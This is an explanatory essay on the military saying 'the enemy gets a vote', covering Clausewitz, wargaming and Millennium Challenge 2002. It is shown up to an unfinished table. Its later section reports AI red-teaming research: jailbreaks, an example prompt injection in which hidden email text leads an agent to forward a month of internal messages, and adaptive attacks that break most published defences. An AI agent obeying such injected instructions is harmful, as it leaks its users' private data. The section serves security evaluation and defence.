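# "The enemy gets a vote" in military planning, AI security and the AI race

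## What does the saying mean, and who said it first?

"The enemy gets a vote" is a saying of the United States military. It means that an opponent makes choices too, so a planner controls only part of what will happen. Soldiers also say that the enemy "has a vote" or "always has a vote". They usually say it to warn a planner who has assumed, often without noticing, that the other side will do nothing. Armies cite it as a reason to use red teams and wargames. A red team is a group that challenges a plan or system, often by acting as the opponent. In a wargame, people make the decisions of opposing sides and see how those decisions interact. People now use the same reasoning in AI security, where attackers can study a defence before they strike, and in arguments about a race between states to build advanced AI.

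The saying means that the result of a plan depends on the opponent's choices as well as the planner's. This is close to trivial, since results also depend on the weather. The saying matters more against a reacting opponent, one that observes or anticipates the plan and changes its conduct in response. The planner's choice then alters the behaviour the planner was trying to predict.

### A guard and two gates

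Suppose a guard can watch only one of two gates, north or south. The guard loses nothing if raiders attack the watched gate and 10 points if they attack the other. In the past, 80% of raids came at the north gate. A guard who always watches north therefore expects to lose 10 points on the remaining 20% of raids, an average of 2 per raid. Always watching south would bring an average loss of 8, so north looks like an easy choice.

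It stays easy until the raiders see that the guard never leaves the north gate. Then they all go south, and every raid causes a loss of 10. Going south is their best response, the choice that serves a party best given what the other side does.

The guard can do better by tossing a coin before each watch. A raid on either gate then has an even chance of meeting the guard, so the average loss is 5. This holds even if the raiders know about the coin, as long as they cannot see how it landed. No other odds do better against raiders who know them. If the guard watches north with probability p, the average loss is 10(1 − p) from a raid in the north and 10p from a raid in the south. The raiders choose the gate with the larger average loss, and that loss is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/2.

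| Guard's plan | Average cost if raids stay 80% north | Average cost if raiders answer the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always north | 2 | 10 |
| North 80% of the time | 3.2 | 8 |
| North half the time | 5 | 5 |

So a loss of 2 was never achievable against raiders who check where the guard is before they attack. That figure was an average over raids on some earlier arrangement of the guard, and the raiders may have favoured the north because the guard then favoured the south. Planning still cut the loss from 10 to 5, and the raiders could do nothing to raise it again.

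All of this assumes that the raiders notice the guard and can switch gates. If they cannot see the guard, or have no road to the south gate, the figure of 2 holds for as long as that lasts, and the coin toss wastes 3 a raid. The saying leaves the planner to find out how well an opponent can observe a plan and how quickly it can switch.

The saying even appears in a 2005 firefighting handbook, with wildfire as "the enemy", as Jonathan Lighter (2012), a lexicographer of American slang, pointed out in *The enemy [always/also] has a vote*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list. Fire can wreck a plan, and it behaves differently when a crew clears the brush in front of it, but it does not break out on the south ridge because the crew is on the north one. If 80% of fires start in the north, a crew that waits there can expect to lose 2 a fire, year after year, and it would be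 foolish to choose a ridge by tossing a coin instead. Applied to wildfire, the maxim is a reminder that things go wrong. With a human opponent, there is also the danger that a reliable pattern may stop holding because somebody acted on it.

### Clausewitz, Moltke and the case for planning

The idea is much older than the wording. In the same mailing-list discussion, John Baker (2012) recalled a remark attributed to the Confederate general George Pickett. When asked after the American Civil War why Pickett's Charge had failed, Pickett supposedly replied that he had always thought the Yankees had something to do with it.

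The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz had developed the same thought into a theory decades earlier in *On War*, published in 1832, the year after his death. He starts from a duel, which he pictures as two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. War, he writes in the first chapter of Book One, is "not the action of a living power upon an inanimate mass". Whatever one side aims at, the other may be aiming at too, and until one side has beaten its enemy, the enemy may still beat it. Each side also matches its effort to the resistance it expects. Clausewitz calls this reciprocal action, and in pure theory it drives both sides to the limit.

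In Book Two, Clausewitz uses the enemy's ability to react to separate war from other skilled work. A craftsman acts on dead matter, and an artist acts on human minds and feelings, which Clausewitz considers alive but passive and yielding. The soldier acts "against a living and reacting force", so Clausewitz thinks war is closer to commercial competition than to any art. Elsewhere in Book Two he uses the same point against the military theorists of his day. Some had reduced victory to bringing superior numbers to one place at one time, and one had reduced it to the angle between an army and its base of supply. He complains that they looked at activity on only one side. The guard who expects to lose 2 a raid makes the same mistake. A few pages later Clausewitz writes that reciprocal action "by its nature, opposes anything like a regular plan", which is the line that sounds most like a case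 against planning.

Terence Holmes (2007) argued in *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* that commentators have made far too much of such passages. They dwell on interaction and friction (Clausewitz's word for the difficulties that make everything in war harder than it looks on paper) and pass over how much Clausewitz says about planning a war. On Holmes's reading, interaction is a reason to forecast the enemy's responses and build them into the plan. Holmes writes that Clausewitz saw prediction as "a key to creating advantages that could prove decisive".

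The first chapter of *On War* offers good support for this. There, each side infers the other's probable designs from his character, his situation and the measures he has taken, and acts on that inference. The "regular plan" sentence also looks milder in context, because it comes from a discussion of what theory can teach and means that general rules cannot settle the individual case. Still, Clausewitz concedes in the same paragraph that unexpected accidents often thwart the plan of a war, so he can't have had great confidence that a forecast would hold. Holmes's argument seems to me enough to refute the reading that plans are useless, but it leaves open how far ahead a commander can usefully see.

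Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff, wrote in *On Strategy* (1871) that a plan of operations cannot reach "with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the bulk of the enemy's forces. He reasoned that a victory or defeat changes the situation so much that nobody can see past the first battle. Moltke was writing about certainty and about a clash with the enemy's main army, but the cruder popular version, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", turns this into a flat prediction that every plan will fail at the first shot.

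Major John Garrett (2000) drew the same contrast in *Plans That Survive First Contact*, a monograph for the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, and added that Moltke went on making plans and winning with them. To find out what kind of plan lasts, Garrett mainly studied the American 9th Infantry Division in 1944. The division's first tactical order in Normandy, on 9 July, was based on a prediction of the battle and failed, and four more orders over the next three days did not fix the problem. In September the division successfully crossed the Meuse in Belgium on a one-page order with a single map overlay, which its headquarters issued four hours beforehand. The order could be so short because intelligence officers had regularly reported what the Germans could do, usually without picking the most likely course. The order itself set out the aim and how units were to work together.

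The evidence is weaker than Garrett's story suggests. He chose the division partly for its record of success, it had three months of fighting behind it by September, and the advance caught many German units unprepared, which left them less able to disrupt the plan. Garrett and Holmes disagree less than they seem to, although Garrett's lasting plans avoid prediction and Clausewitz, in Holmes's account, prizes it. The guard with the coin doesn't know which gate the raiders will choose tonight, but has foreseen that they could use either one and will exploit any habit, and that is enough to plan on.

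Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, explained the popular version in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2003), twelve days into the invasion of Iraq. He told reporters that a war plan doesn't survive the first day of battle because "everyone goes to school on each other". But the biggest change he listed was caused by Turkey, not the enemy. Its parliament had voted against letting the 4th Infantry Division enter Iraq through Turkey. General Richard Myers, speaking beside him, said of the Iraqis' attempts to adjust, "They try, but it's futile." Saddam Hussein's government fell within days, but the insurgency that followed lasted for years.

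### The wording in print

No one has found an author for the saying. The earliest example on the American Dialect Society's mailing list is from the Second World War. Lighter's opening post in the discussion (2012) quotes the journal *Army Ordnance*: "The enemy has a vote on where, when, and how we fight." Lighter found the line in a Google Books snippet, which shows only a few lines of a scanned page and can carry the wrong year. He accepted the date of 1943 because the text mentions the War Production Board, which oversaw American war industry from 1942 to 1945. A wartime date therefore looks safe, though 1943 itself is a little less certain.

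Garson O'Toole (2012), who researches the origins of quotations, found the phrase in "5 To 2 Support", an editorial published during the Vietnam War in the *News and Courier* of Charleston, South Carolina, on 19 May 1972. The editorial argued that domestic opinion is only one factor in making war. It added that the enemy also has a vote, which could prove decisive if division at home wore down the American will to fight. The metaphor is closer to literal here than usual, because the enemy's influence runs through actual voters.

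Lighter (2026) gives two more examples in *The enemy has a vote*, a later post to the same list. In 1994 Todd Ebel wrote in a paper for the Army's staff college that combat power is relative "because the enemy always has a vote". His sentence opens with "Of course", as if he were repeating a commonplace. In May 2008 *National Review* used the same wording to say that a country doesn't always get to fight the war it prefers.

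An example from 2002, which Lighter marked as unverified, falls between those two. It comes from a volume of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee on Afghanistan, where the statement that the enemy "has a vote on when victory is decisive" is followed by the question of who decides on surrender when the enemy is a terrorist organisation. The long gaps between the early examples probably reflect what libraries have scanned more than what soldiers were saying. In 2012 Lighter counted 429,000 raw Google hits, a very rough measure, but the saying was in neither of the two standard reference books he checked. By March 2026 he called it "currently frequent".

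All of these examples use "has" rather than "gets". The earliest dated use of "gets a vote" found so far is from May 2010, but it is very unlikely to be the first, because the man who said it presented it as something soldiers say all the time.

### James Mattis

That man was James Mattis, the Marine general who later became defence secretary under President Trump. People now often credit him with the saying. In *Gen. James Mattis Q&A*, an interview for the newspaper *Defense News*, Vago Muradian (2010) asked him for the real lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. Mattis answered that no war is over until the enemy says so. Americans may think or declare that it is over, he said, but "the enemy gets a vote, as we're often saying in the military". The last part of that quotation disclaims authorship, and the 1943 and 1972 examples support him.

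Mattis's 2010 remark was also about how wars end. In a 2008 memorandum, he had attacked effects-based operations, a method he thought relied too heavily on prediction, but the 2010 remark makes a different point. Both sides have to stop fighting for a war to end, so either can prolong it. To defeat a plan, the raiders have to work out where the guard is standing and go to the other gate. To prolong a war, they only have to keep coming after the guard has gone home, which takes persistence but no particular insight into anyone's plan. Clausewitz made a similar observation in a short section of his first chapter on why results in war are never absolute, where he wrote that the beaten state often regards its defeat as a passing evil that politics may later repair.

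In later interviews, Mattis returns more clearly to the idea than to the phrase. In NPR's *Jim Mattis*, a 2019 interview about his memoir, he complains of orders to weaken the Taliban and build up the Afghan army while withdrawing on a strict timetable, "independent of circumstances on the ground". His complaint fits the saying reasonably well, but it is poor evidence that he used it habitually.

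The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 gave Mattis an obvious occasion to use the saying. Speaking in Houston that March, he warned that if Trump declared victory and pulled back, Iran "would now say we own the Strait", meaning the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil. He had made almost exactly the same argument in 2010. However, the saying does not appear in his remarks in Axios' *We're in a tough spot* (2026), or in the highlights of a television interview from the same week in Small Wars Journal's *Jim Mattis & Ryan Holiday* (2026). In the interview, he calls war "fundamentally unpredictable" and doubts that the Iranian government will fall soon. Neither source is evidence that he used the saying about Iran.

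The Bulwark's *Iran Gets a Vote in This War*, an essay from the same month, does apply the saying to Iran, and calls it a truism that everyone in the American forces knows and often repeats. The essay accuses the administration of assuming that military superiority would let it decide when and how the war ended. Iran replied with missiles and drones across the region and threats to shipping. The American navy then had to guard against these attacks, and a destroyer defending an aircraft carrier cannot also escort tankers hundreds of miles away. The charge that nobody had planned for this rests largely on public statements and shifting war aims, which are weak evidence of what military staffs had prepared. But the essay draws the same lesson from the saying as Holmes draws from Clausewitz. Commanders should plan because a thinking, adapting adversary makes war unpredictable, and those who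 have worked through a plan and wargamed it can better improvise when the fighting starts.

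## Why do armies answer it with red teams and wargames?

A planner who accepts that the enemy will react still has to guess how. If planners ask themselves "What would I do in their place?", the answer comes from someone who wrote the plan and wants it to work. One reason for red teaming, according to the *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's former school for red teams, is that people assume others, "even on the other side of the world", share their beliefs and habits. Soldiers call this mistake mirror-imaging. To avoid it, armies have someone else make the enemy's choices and try to beat the plan before the real enemy can.

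*Seven Reflections of a Red Commander* (Sullivan, 2024) approvingly quotes Captain William McCarty-Little, who brought wargaming to the US Naval War College in the 1880s and wanted "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Ian Sullivan had played in twelve American military wargames over five years, nine of them as commander of Red. He opens with a game in which, he writes, "the enemy gets a vote". Blue had assembled its largest seaborne assault force since Okinawa in 1945. Red struck at long range, before Blue could use its full strength, and concentrated on the amphibious ships, which can land troops on an open beach. None of them reached the shore. The Army's transports sailed on behind them, but they could unload only in a working port.

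To play like this, a Red commander studies how the real adversary fights, uses that knowledge to plan a campaign with help from intelligence experts, and afterwards explains Red's decisions to Blue. Red players also get far more practice. Sullivan says that for many Blue players, a wargame is the first time they have tried to carry out their own war plan. This difference in experience makes Red a demanding opponent, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because Blue may lose through inexperience rather than a flaw in the plan.

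### Letting both sides learn

One way round this is to let Blue try again. *Red Teaming* (Sandoz, 2001), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, argues for doing so on the basis of an experiment called J9901. US Joint Forces Command, which was then responsible for developing new ways for the services to fight together, ran the experiment in 1999 and 2000, and John Sandoz led the red team. In a scenario set in about 2015, Blue had to find and destroy mobile ballistic missiles on the ground, using a simulated network of sensors and a cell of analysts who tracked the launchers.

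Before the simulation began, each side in turn described its planned moves aloud while the other listened and improved its own ideas. They then played a series of trials. As Blue got better at tracking vehicles, Red turned to deception, fired its missiles in salvos and made more use of towns, and Blue's sensors did worse. Blue changed its methods in reply, sometimes in the middle of a trial. A single game would have stopped at the first or second of these steps. Sandoz wanted many trials, ideally with different players, and thought organisers had to stop expecting to validate a concept and be willing to see it fail.

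Sandoz was judging an exercise in which he had led one side, and he gives no figures for how much either side improved. Red was also not entirely free, since it had to keep up a certain rate of fire and could not launch from towns or forests or mount aggressive air defences. Some of these limits made sense, because if Red had shot down the sensors at once, nobody would have learned how to manage them.

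Playing the enemy also leaves part of the plan untested. Most of the *Red Team Handbook* is about getting a staff to question its own beliefs. Its tools include a check of key assumptions and the premortem, in which planners imagine that the plan has already failed and work out why. Gerber (2026) explains in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that wargames cannot replace this work, because a plan can do well against Red while resting on a false belief about allied troops, supplies or politics. For example, someone playing the raiders will soon notice that the guard never leaves the north gate, but may never ask whether there is a third gate that isn't on the map.

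### Millennium Challenge 2002

Sandoz wanted red teams to attack ideas such as "Rapid Decisive Operations", the hope that American forces could win quickly through better information and closely coordinated pressure. Eighteen months later, Joint Forces Command tested this idea in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that Congress had ordered. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, gives the fullest account, based on interviews with most of the senior people involved. The exercise took two years to develop, cost $250 million and involved 13,500 service members at nine live training sites and 17 simulation sites. It ran from 24 July to 15 August.

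The scenario was set in 2007, in and around the Persian Gulf. Lieutenant General B. B. Bell led the 350-person Blue team. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the 90-person Red team, which most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. General Buck Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, had picked Van Riper because he was a "devious sort of guy", and announced beforehand that Red could win. Van Riper had some reason to doubt this. In an exercise the year before, the umpires in the control cell had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were.

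Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first. Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats packed with explosives rushed the fleet. The volume of fire overwhelmed the radar system protecting the fleet. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and several cruisers, in what Van Riper remembered as "five, maybe ten minutes".

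Blue had missed some clear warnings. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes a rehearsal on 26 July in which Red flew about two-thirds of the aircraft it meant to use. Blue did not react, although its own intelligence summary had reported eleven days earlier that Red seemed to be practising near-simultaneous strikes on a valuable ship. Because Blue was skilled at intercepting signals, Red sent its most sensitive messages by courier, and its control towers used flashing lights to clear aircraft for take-off.

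Kernan ordered the control cell to refloat the fleet. Bell's team applied what it had learned and beat off Red's later attacks, but control also began to restrict Red's choices. It forbade Red to use chemical weapons or to fire on the aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, and ordered Red to place its air defences in the open, where Blue could destroy them. Under one revised rule for the night hours, only Blue's ground forces could start a fight. On 29 July, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Red's chief of staff. Van Riper told his team to follow them, gave up command and stayed on as an adviser. A week later, Blue's planners found that they could not gather enough force to capture four defended islands, so control had Red script a surrender on two of them.

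Van Riper put his objections in a secret report dated 12 August. The Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it. He complained that the controllers had worked backwards from the number of ships Blue needed and ruled that only four were destroyed, none of them a major warship. He also noted that Blue had fired 67 more interceptors of one type than the Navy could have owned by then, even if the first batch had arrived a year early. His main complaint was that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, so nobody could use the results to judge the concepts.

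### Why the organisers restarted it

Kernan and Major General Dean Cash, who ran the command's experiments, gave their side at a Pentagon press conference that September, recorded in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real troops were waiting to land, and the command had its transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Kernan said that if Red had spread long-lasting chemicals on the landing area, a real commander would have waited or gone elsewhere, but the exercise had no time to wait and no other training ground to use.

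Cash also disputed the realism of the attack. The live ships had to keep to training lanes close to the coast, and the simulation moved the virtual fleet to match, which put ships that would normally fight from beyond the horizon in view of the shore. The operators had also switched off the simulated ships' defences because they had begun firing at civilian traffic. Cash added that Van Riper had ignored the character written for him, and that some of his moves "made no sense" for that character. Van Riper replied in his report that the character he had received was plainly willing to use chemical weapons if Blue invaded.

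Refloating the ships was reasonable because time was short. The modelling problems are good reason to doubt the figure of 19 lost ships, though perhaps only slightly. After a fault was found in how the models handled missiles launched from aircraft, a retired naval officer removed every hit by those missiles from the count and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer. That correction doesn't account for the fleet's position, or for missiles fired from the ground and from other ships.

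But however well or badly the computer modelled missiles, Blue's staff did not see the attack coming. Cash, who could watch both sides, said they had "absolutely no idea", although Bell himself had sensed something. The staff were relying on operational net assessment, a new method of pooling intelligence about an enemy and one of the concepts being tested. Cash said the method had obviously failed.

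Even so, the later Blue victories shouldn't be treated as evidence for the concepts. Kernan insisted that Van Riper had mistaken an experiment for a training exercise, and that an experiment needs tighter control. But an experiment to test whether a concept works against a reacting opponent needs such an opponent even more than a training exercise does. Kernan also denied that Joint Forces Command had decided anything in advance, but the command admitted in its final report that it had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted". Zenko doesn't blame only the command. He points out that Van Riper already thought the concepts were dangerous and set out to win outright to expose them.

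Even without the scripting, one game could not have shown much. A plan that a competent Red would beat half the time has an even chance of surviving one game, but only one chance in 32 of surviving five, if the games are independent. A loss is more informative because it shows that the plan can be beaten, provided the enemy could really do what Red did. But it shows little about how often a real enemy would find or choose that approach.

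Anderson and Dilegge (2015), in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, therefore tell organisers never to claim that a single wargame has validated anything. Both had belonged to red teams connected with the exercise. They report that the people who developed the concepts also oversaw Red, Blue, the control cell and the analysis, and that the command ignored a warning of trouble Van Riper's team had given in a rehearsal. Thomas Nagle, a retired Army strategist, argues in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* for small games that people can easily reset and play again. The exercise cost $250 million and had troops waiting on the runway, which made it very hard to reset and replay.

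### Effects-based operations

The exercise was also meant to test effects-based operations, in which planners first decide what reaction they want from the enemy, then look for the action most likely to cause it. That action may not require much destruction. David Deptula, an Air Force officer, used the approach to plan the bombing of Iraq in 1991, and his first attack plan had a column headed "effects". John Correll, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Assault on EBO* (2013), notes that the Iraqis shut down some power plants to keep them from being bombed. The planners got the blackout they wanted without destroying those plants.

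Joint Forces Command later combined this idea with operational net assessment and with system-of-systems analysis, which treats an enemy as a set of linked political, economic and military systems. The command hoped to trace how an action in one place would produce results elsewhere. Cash recalled that two years before the exercise, he had imagined feeding a problem into a "smart box" and collecting the possible courses of action from the other side. By September 2002 he had given up that idea, and Kernan said of effects-based operations, "it ain't ready yet". Van Riper had seen hardly any sign of the method from Red's side. The exercise was a poor test of it because Blue rejected all his offers to negotiate and then bombed very widely.

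The saying is an obvious objection to effects-based operations, a method that depends on forecasting the enemy's reaction. Mattis took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007 and dropped the method on 14 August 2008, two years before his remark about the enemy's vote. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he wrote that it assumed predictability nobody could achieve and required knowledge of the enemy that nobody could get. He argued that the enemy's free will "denies predictability in most aspects of war". He also cited studies that partly blamed the method for Israel's poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. He kept it for "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners can measure what an attack does.

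Air Force officers replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version of effects-based operations. Deptula said that Joint Forces Command had turned a way of thinking into a checklist with dozens of steps. Two Air Force colonels, Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, blamed the command for promising "unattainable predictability" and tying a useful idea to computer models that could not provide that predictability. Even Van Riper, who welcomed the memorandum, agreed that the command's version had done the most damage. Correll suspected that the ground forces were also protecting their budgets, though the Air Force had budgets to protect too.

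The two sides hardly disagreed about the computerised version. They still differed over whether a planner can sensibly aim at a reaction, and the example of the Iraqi power plants suggests that a planner sometimes can. The operators were free to choose, and they shut down the plants, as Deptula wanted, because that was their best response. Mattis had a stronger case about long chains of consequences, where each forecast depends on the one before. His memorandum is convincing as an attack on false certainty, but his argument didn't justify banning the whole vocabulary.

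### Do red teams improve decisions?

There is little evidence that red teams improve plans, and most of it is testimony. Bell called Millennium Challenge a "eureka" moment and estimated that he set up at least 20 red teams in his later commands. It is encouraging that a beaten commander valued the experience, but nobody has shown that it improved his later plans. In *Maximize Your Returns*, Oren (2026) calls for trained red-team members in Army units down to the battalion. He relies on an interview with a retired general about the 1989 invasion of Panama, and on the deception before the Normandy landings, some sixty years before the Army had a red-team school. Neither case compares similar staffs with and without a red team. Such a comparison would be hard in war but should be possible in exercises.

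Gerber gives a more telling example from her time on the red team at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. In 2013, the command's plans were based on the assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team disputed both. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber recalls these two successes but doesn't count the warnings that turned out wrong, so they can't show how reliable the team was. Even these good warnings went to waste, because although the planners accepted that the team might be right, nobody had ordered them to write an alternative plan and no rule required them to present the alternatives to decision-makers. Gerber would require commanders to hear a red team's findings and planners to record their reasons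 for rejecting them.

Commanders ignored the results of wargames long before there were red teams. The U.S. Naval Institute (2002) recalled that when Japanese officers gamed the Battle of Midway in advance, Red sank several of their carriers, and the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. Putting ships back into a game is harmless if the planners keep worrying about how they lost them. Sullivan borrows three conditions from Zenko for avoiding this kind of failure. Blue must accept that it may have a weakness, recruit the best Red players it can find, and let them report truthfully. Kernan met the second condition in 2002 when he chose Van Riper.

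The US military has since cut back on part of this work. The Army closed its red-team school in 2021. Oren puts the saving at $2.5 million, a hundredth of what Millennium Challenge cost. In September 2024, he found only 235 posts for trained red-team members in the whole Army, including the National Guard and Reserve. Both he and Gerber advocate red teaming, and Gerber trained in the Army's programme, but the decline they describe doesn't cover everything called red teaming. Many commands kept cells that play the enemy, the Navy is expanding its own, and Sullivan sees wargaming becoming more important to the Army. According to Gerber, the commands mainly gave up the standing teams that questioned their own side's reasoning. She expects their absence to matter more as planners adopt AI tools, which can give confident answers based on assumptions that nobody has checked.

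## What happens when AI defences face attackers who adapt?

A red team can attack a language model thousands of times, wiping the model's memory between attempts, whereas the organisers of Millennium Challenge could not afford to run their war game again. AI security therefore offers far better evidence than war about how a plan fares against an opponent who reacts.

Most of these tests concern two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user writes an input meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. In a prompt injection, somebody else hides instructions in material that the model will read, and the user is the victim. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, the *System Card* (2026), gives the example of an email containing hidden text that asks for a month of internal messages. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people, and if one of them tells an AI agent to summarise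 their inbox, the agent may read the text and forward the messages.

Developers have often used static tests, in which they run a fixed list of known attacks against a defence and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The people who wrote the attacks had never seen the defence, so the list is a record of what worked against something else, like the guard's figure of 80% for raids at the north gate. In real use, the developer releases the defence and the attacker then looks for a best response to it. An adaptive attack adds this step to the test, because somebody designs or revises it for the particular defence. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner asked for adaptive evaluation of image classifiers in 2018.

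Security researchers mostly make this point without saying "the enemy gets a vote". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes an essay in which Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan list the proposed defences against prompt injection and an attacker's response to each. The essay's title uses a different military term, the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act).

### Twelve defences

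The nearest thing to the saying in AI security is the title of a 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences, tailoring each attack to the defence's design. Three defences changed the wording of the model's instructions, and three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four were filters, separate programs that try to spot an attack. The last two relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

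The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mainly used automated attackers. A program proposed an input, scored the system's response and used the better attempts to write new ones. For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, one of the trained models, rose from 2% on a static test to 96% under adaptive attack. A filter called PIGuard did better than most, with 71% of attacks succeeding.

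The static attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to the model could therefore have reported a perfect score against the static attacks.

The search beat MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check, 76% of the time without information about how it worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers supplied the design. Keeping the design secret therefore gave some protection, but an attacker who could try things and watch the results usually succeeded without knowing it.

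Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried prompt injections for $20,000 in prizes. Both the people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The people broke all 29, and the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them broke it. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

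### One try or fifteen

An adaptive attacker in such a test usually has two advantages over a fixed list of attacks. It learns, and it gets more tries. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated these two effects. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, such as by revealing a password or approving a paper it should reject. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Every pairing played each scenario five times, for a total of 945 battles. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

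When only the first round counted, attackers beat Opus and GPT-5.4 in none of the battles and Gemini in 1%. Over 15 rounds, they beat Opus in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%. Both sets of figures come from the same battles, so the defenders had not changed. The rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers stopped to save computing costs.

More tries would raise the score even for an attacker who learned nothing. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 14% after 15 attempts and 87% after 200. To separate learning from repetition, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three of the scenarios, giving two attackers the same 15 tries. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, while the attacker that couldn't see them won none, so in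 those scenarios at least, the wins came from learning rather than repetition.

They also replayed the inputs from 62 winning battles. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. This largely explains the low scores on static tests, which mostly use attacks that people developed against other models.

Two further results relate to Sandoz's advice to let both sides learn and to change the players. When the defender could remember earlier rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31% on the scenarios tested, though a real attacker can often avoid this by opening a new session. The three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct winning inputs as the best of them alone, though in three times as many battles. A defence that has held off one red team may therefore still fail against another.

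The experiment was fairly small, with five battles in most combinations, and the defenders produced only text, with no real tools to misuse, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail in an office. Comparisons between conditions are more useful because the scenarios stay the same.

### What the laboratories now measure

Some developers have started to publish adaptive tests of their own. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 reports both static and adaptive tests. The static test used 1,804 prompt injections from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model.

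For the adaptive test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 2.68% on Opus 5, so Opus now looked safer. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the stronger attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 and 90.93% on Opus 5, reversing the ranking.

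The figure for Fable 5.1 includes answers from an older model, Opus 4.8, because a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests sent about 64% of the traffic there. Every successful attack in that test was on Opus 4.8's answers, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But users get whichever model the filter selects, so the combined figure is the one that matters to them. An additional check on incoming material cut that figure to 12.80%, although the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

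Adaptive attackers do not always win. Gray Swan's attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts when Fable 5.1 was operating a computer through its screen instead of writing code.

Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, but the strongest adaptive search got Opus 4.8 to comply with roughly 11% of the requests.

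OpenAI has built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which sends a prompt, observes the answer and tries again. According to The Hacker News (2026), the company used it in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed a sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives Sol's failure rate as about 0.05% on GPT-Red's direct attacks, and 3.77% when the instructions arrived inside other content. The 0.05% figure is hard to interpret because Sol trained against GPT-Red, and an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

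For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks that earlier testing had found, then used its newest automated attackers to look for others. Rerunning old attacks is a static test. It is useful for checking whether a vulnerability the company thought it had fixed has returned, but it cannot find new ones.

### Are the test attackers too strong?

A developer can fairly reply that nobody outside a laboratory attacks like this. Anthropic calls its adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 attempts. A real attacker doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent and risks detection with every try. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence works at all, and say they did not study how hard it is to break.

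This is a good reason not to read 57% or 90% as a forecast, but it is a weaker reason to relax. An attacker can rent the same public model, practise in private and send only what worked, and the replay experiment suggests such an input will often work again. With prompt injection, each recipient of the email is another try. The test attacker is also not stronger in every way. Gray Swan had trained the first of its two attackers against older Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so it was well adapted to the scenarios but had never trained against the models it was attacking.

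The other half of the reply is that a defence can be worth having even if attackers can break it. Nasr and colleagues published enough detail to estimate roughly how much such a defence helps. The table shows their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent handling office and travel tasks. The last column leaves out scenarios that the search had not broken after 800 tries.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median tries to first success |
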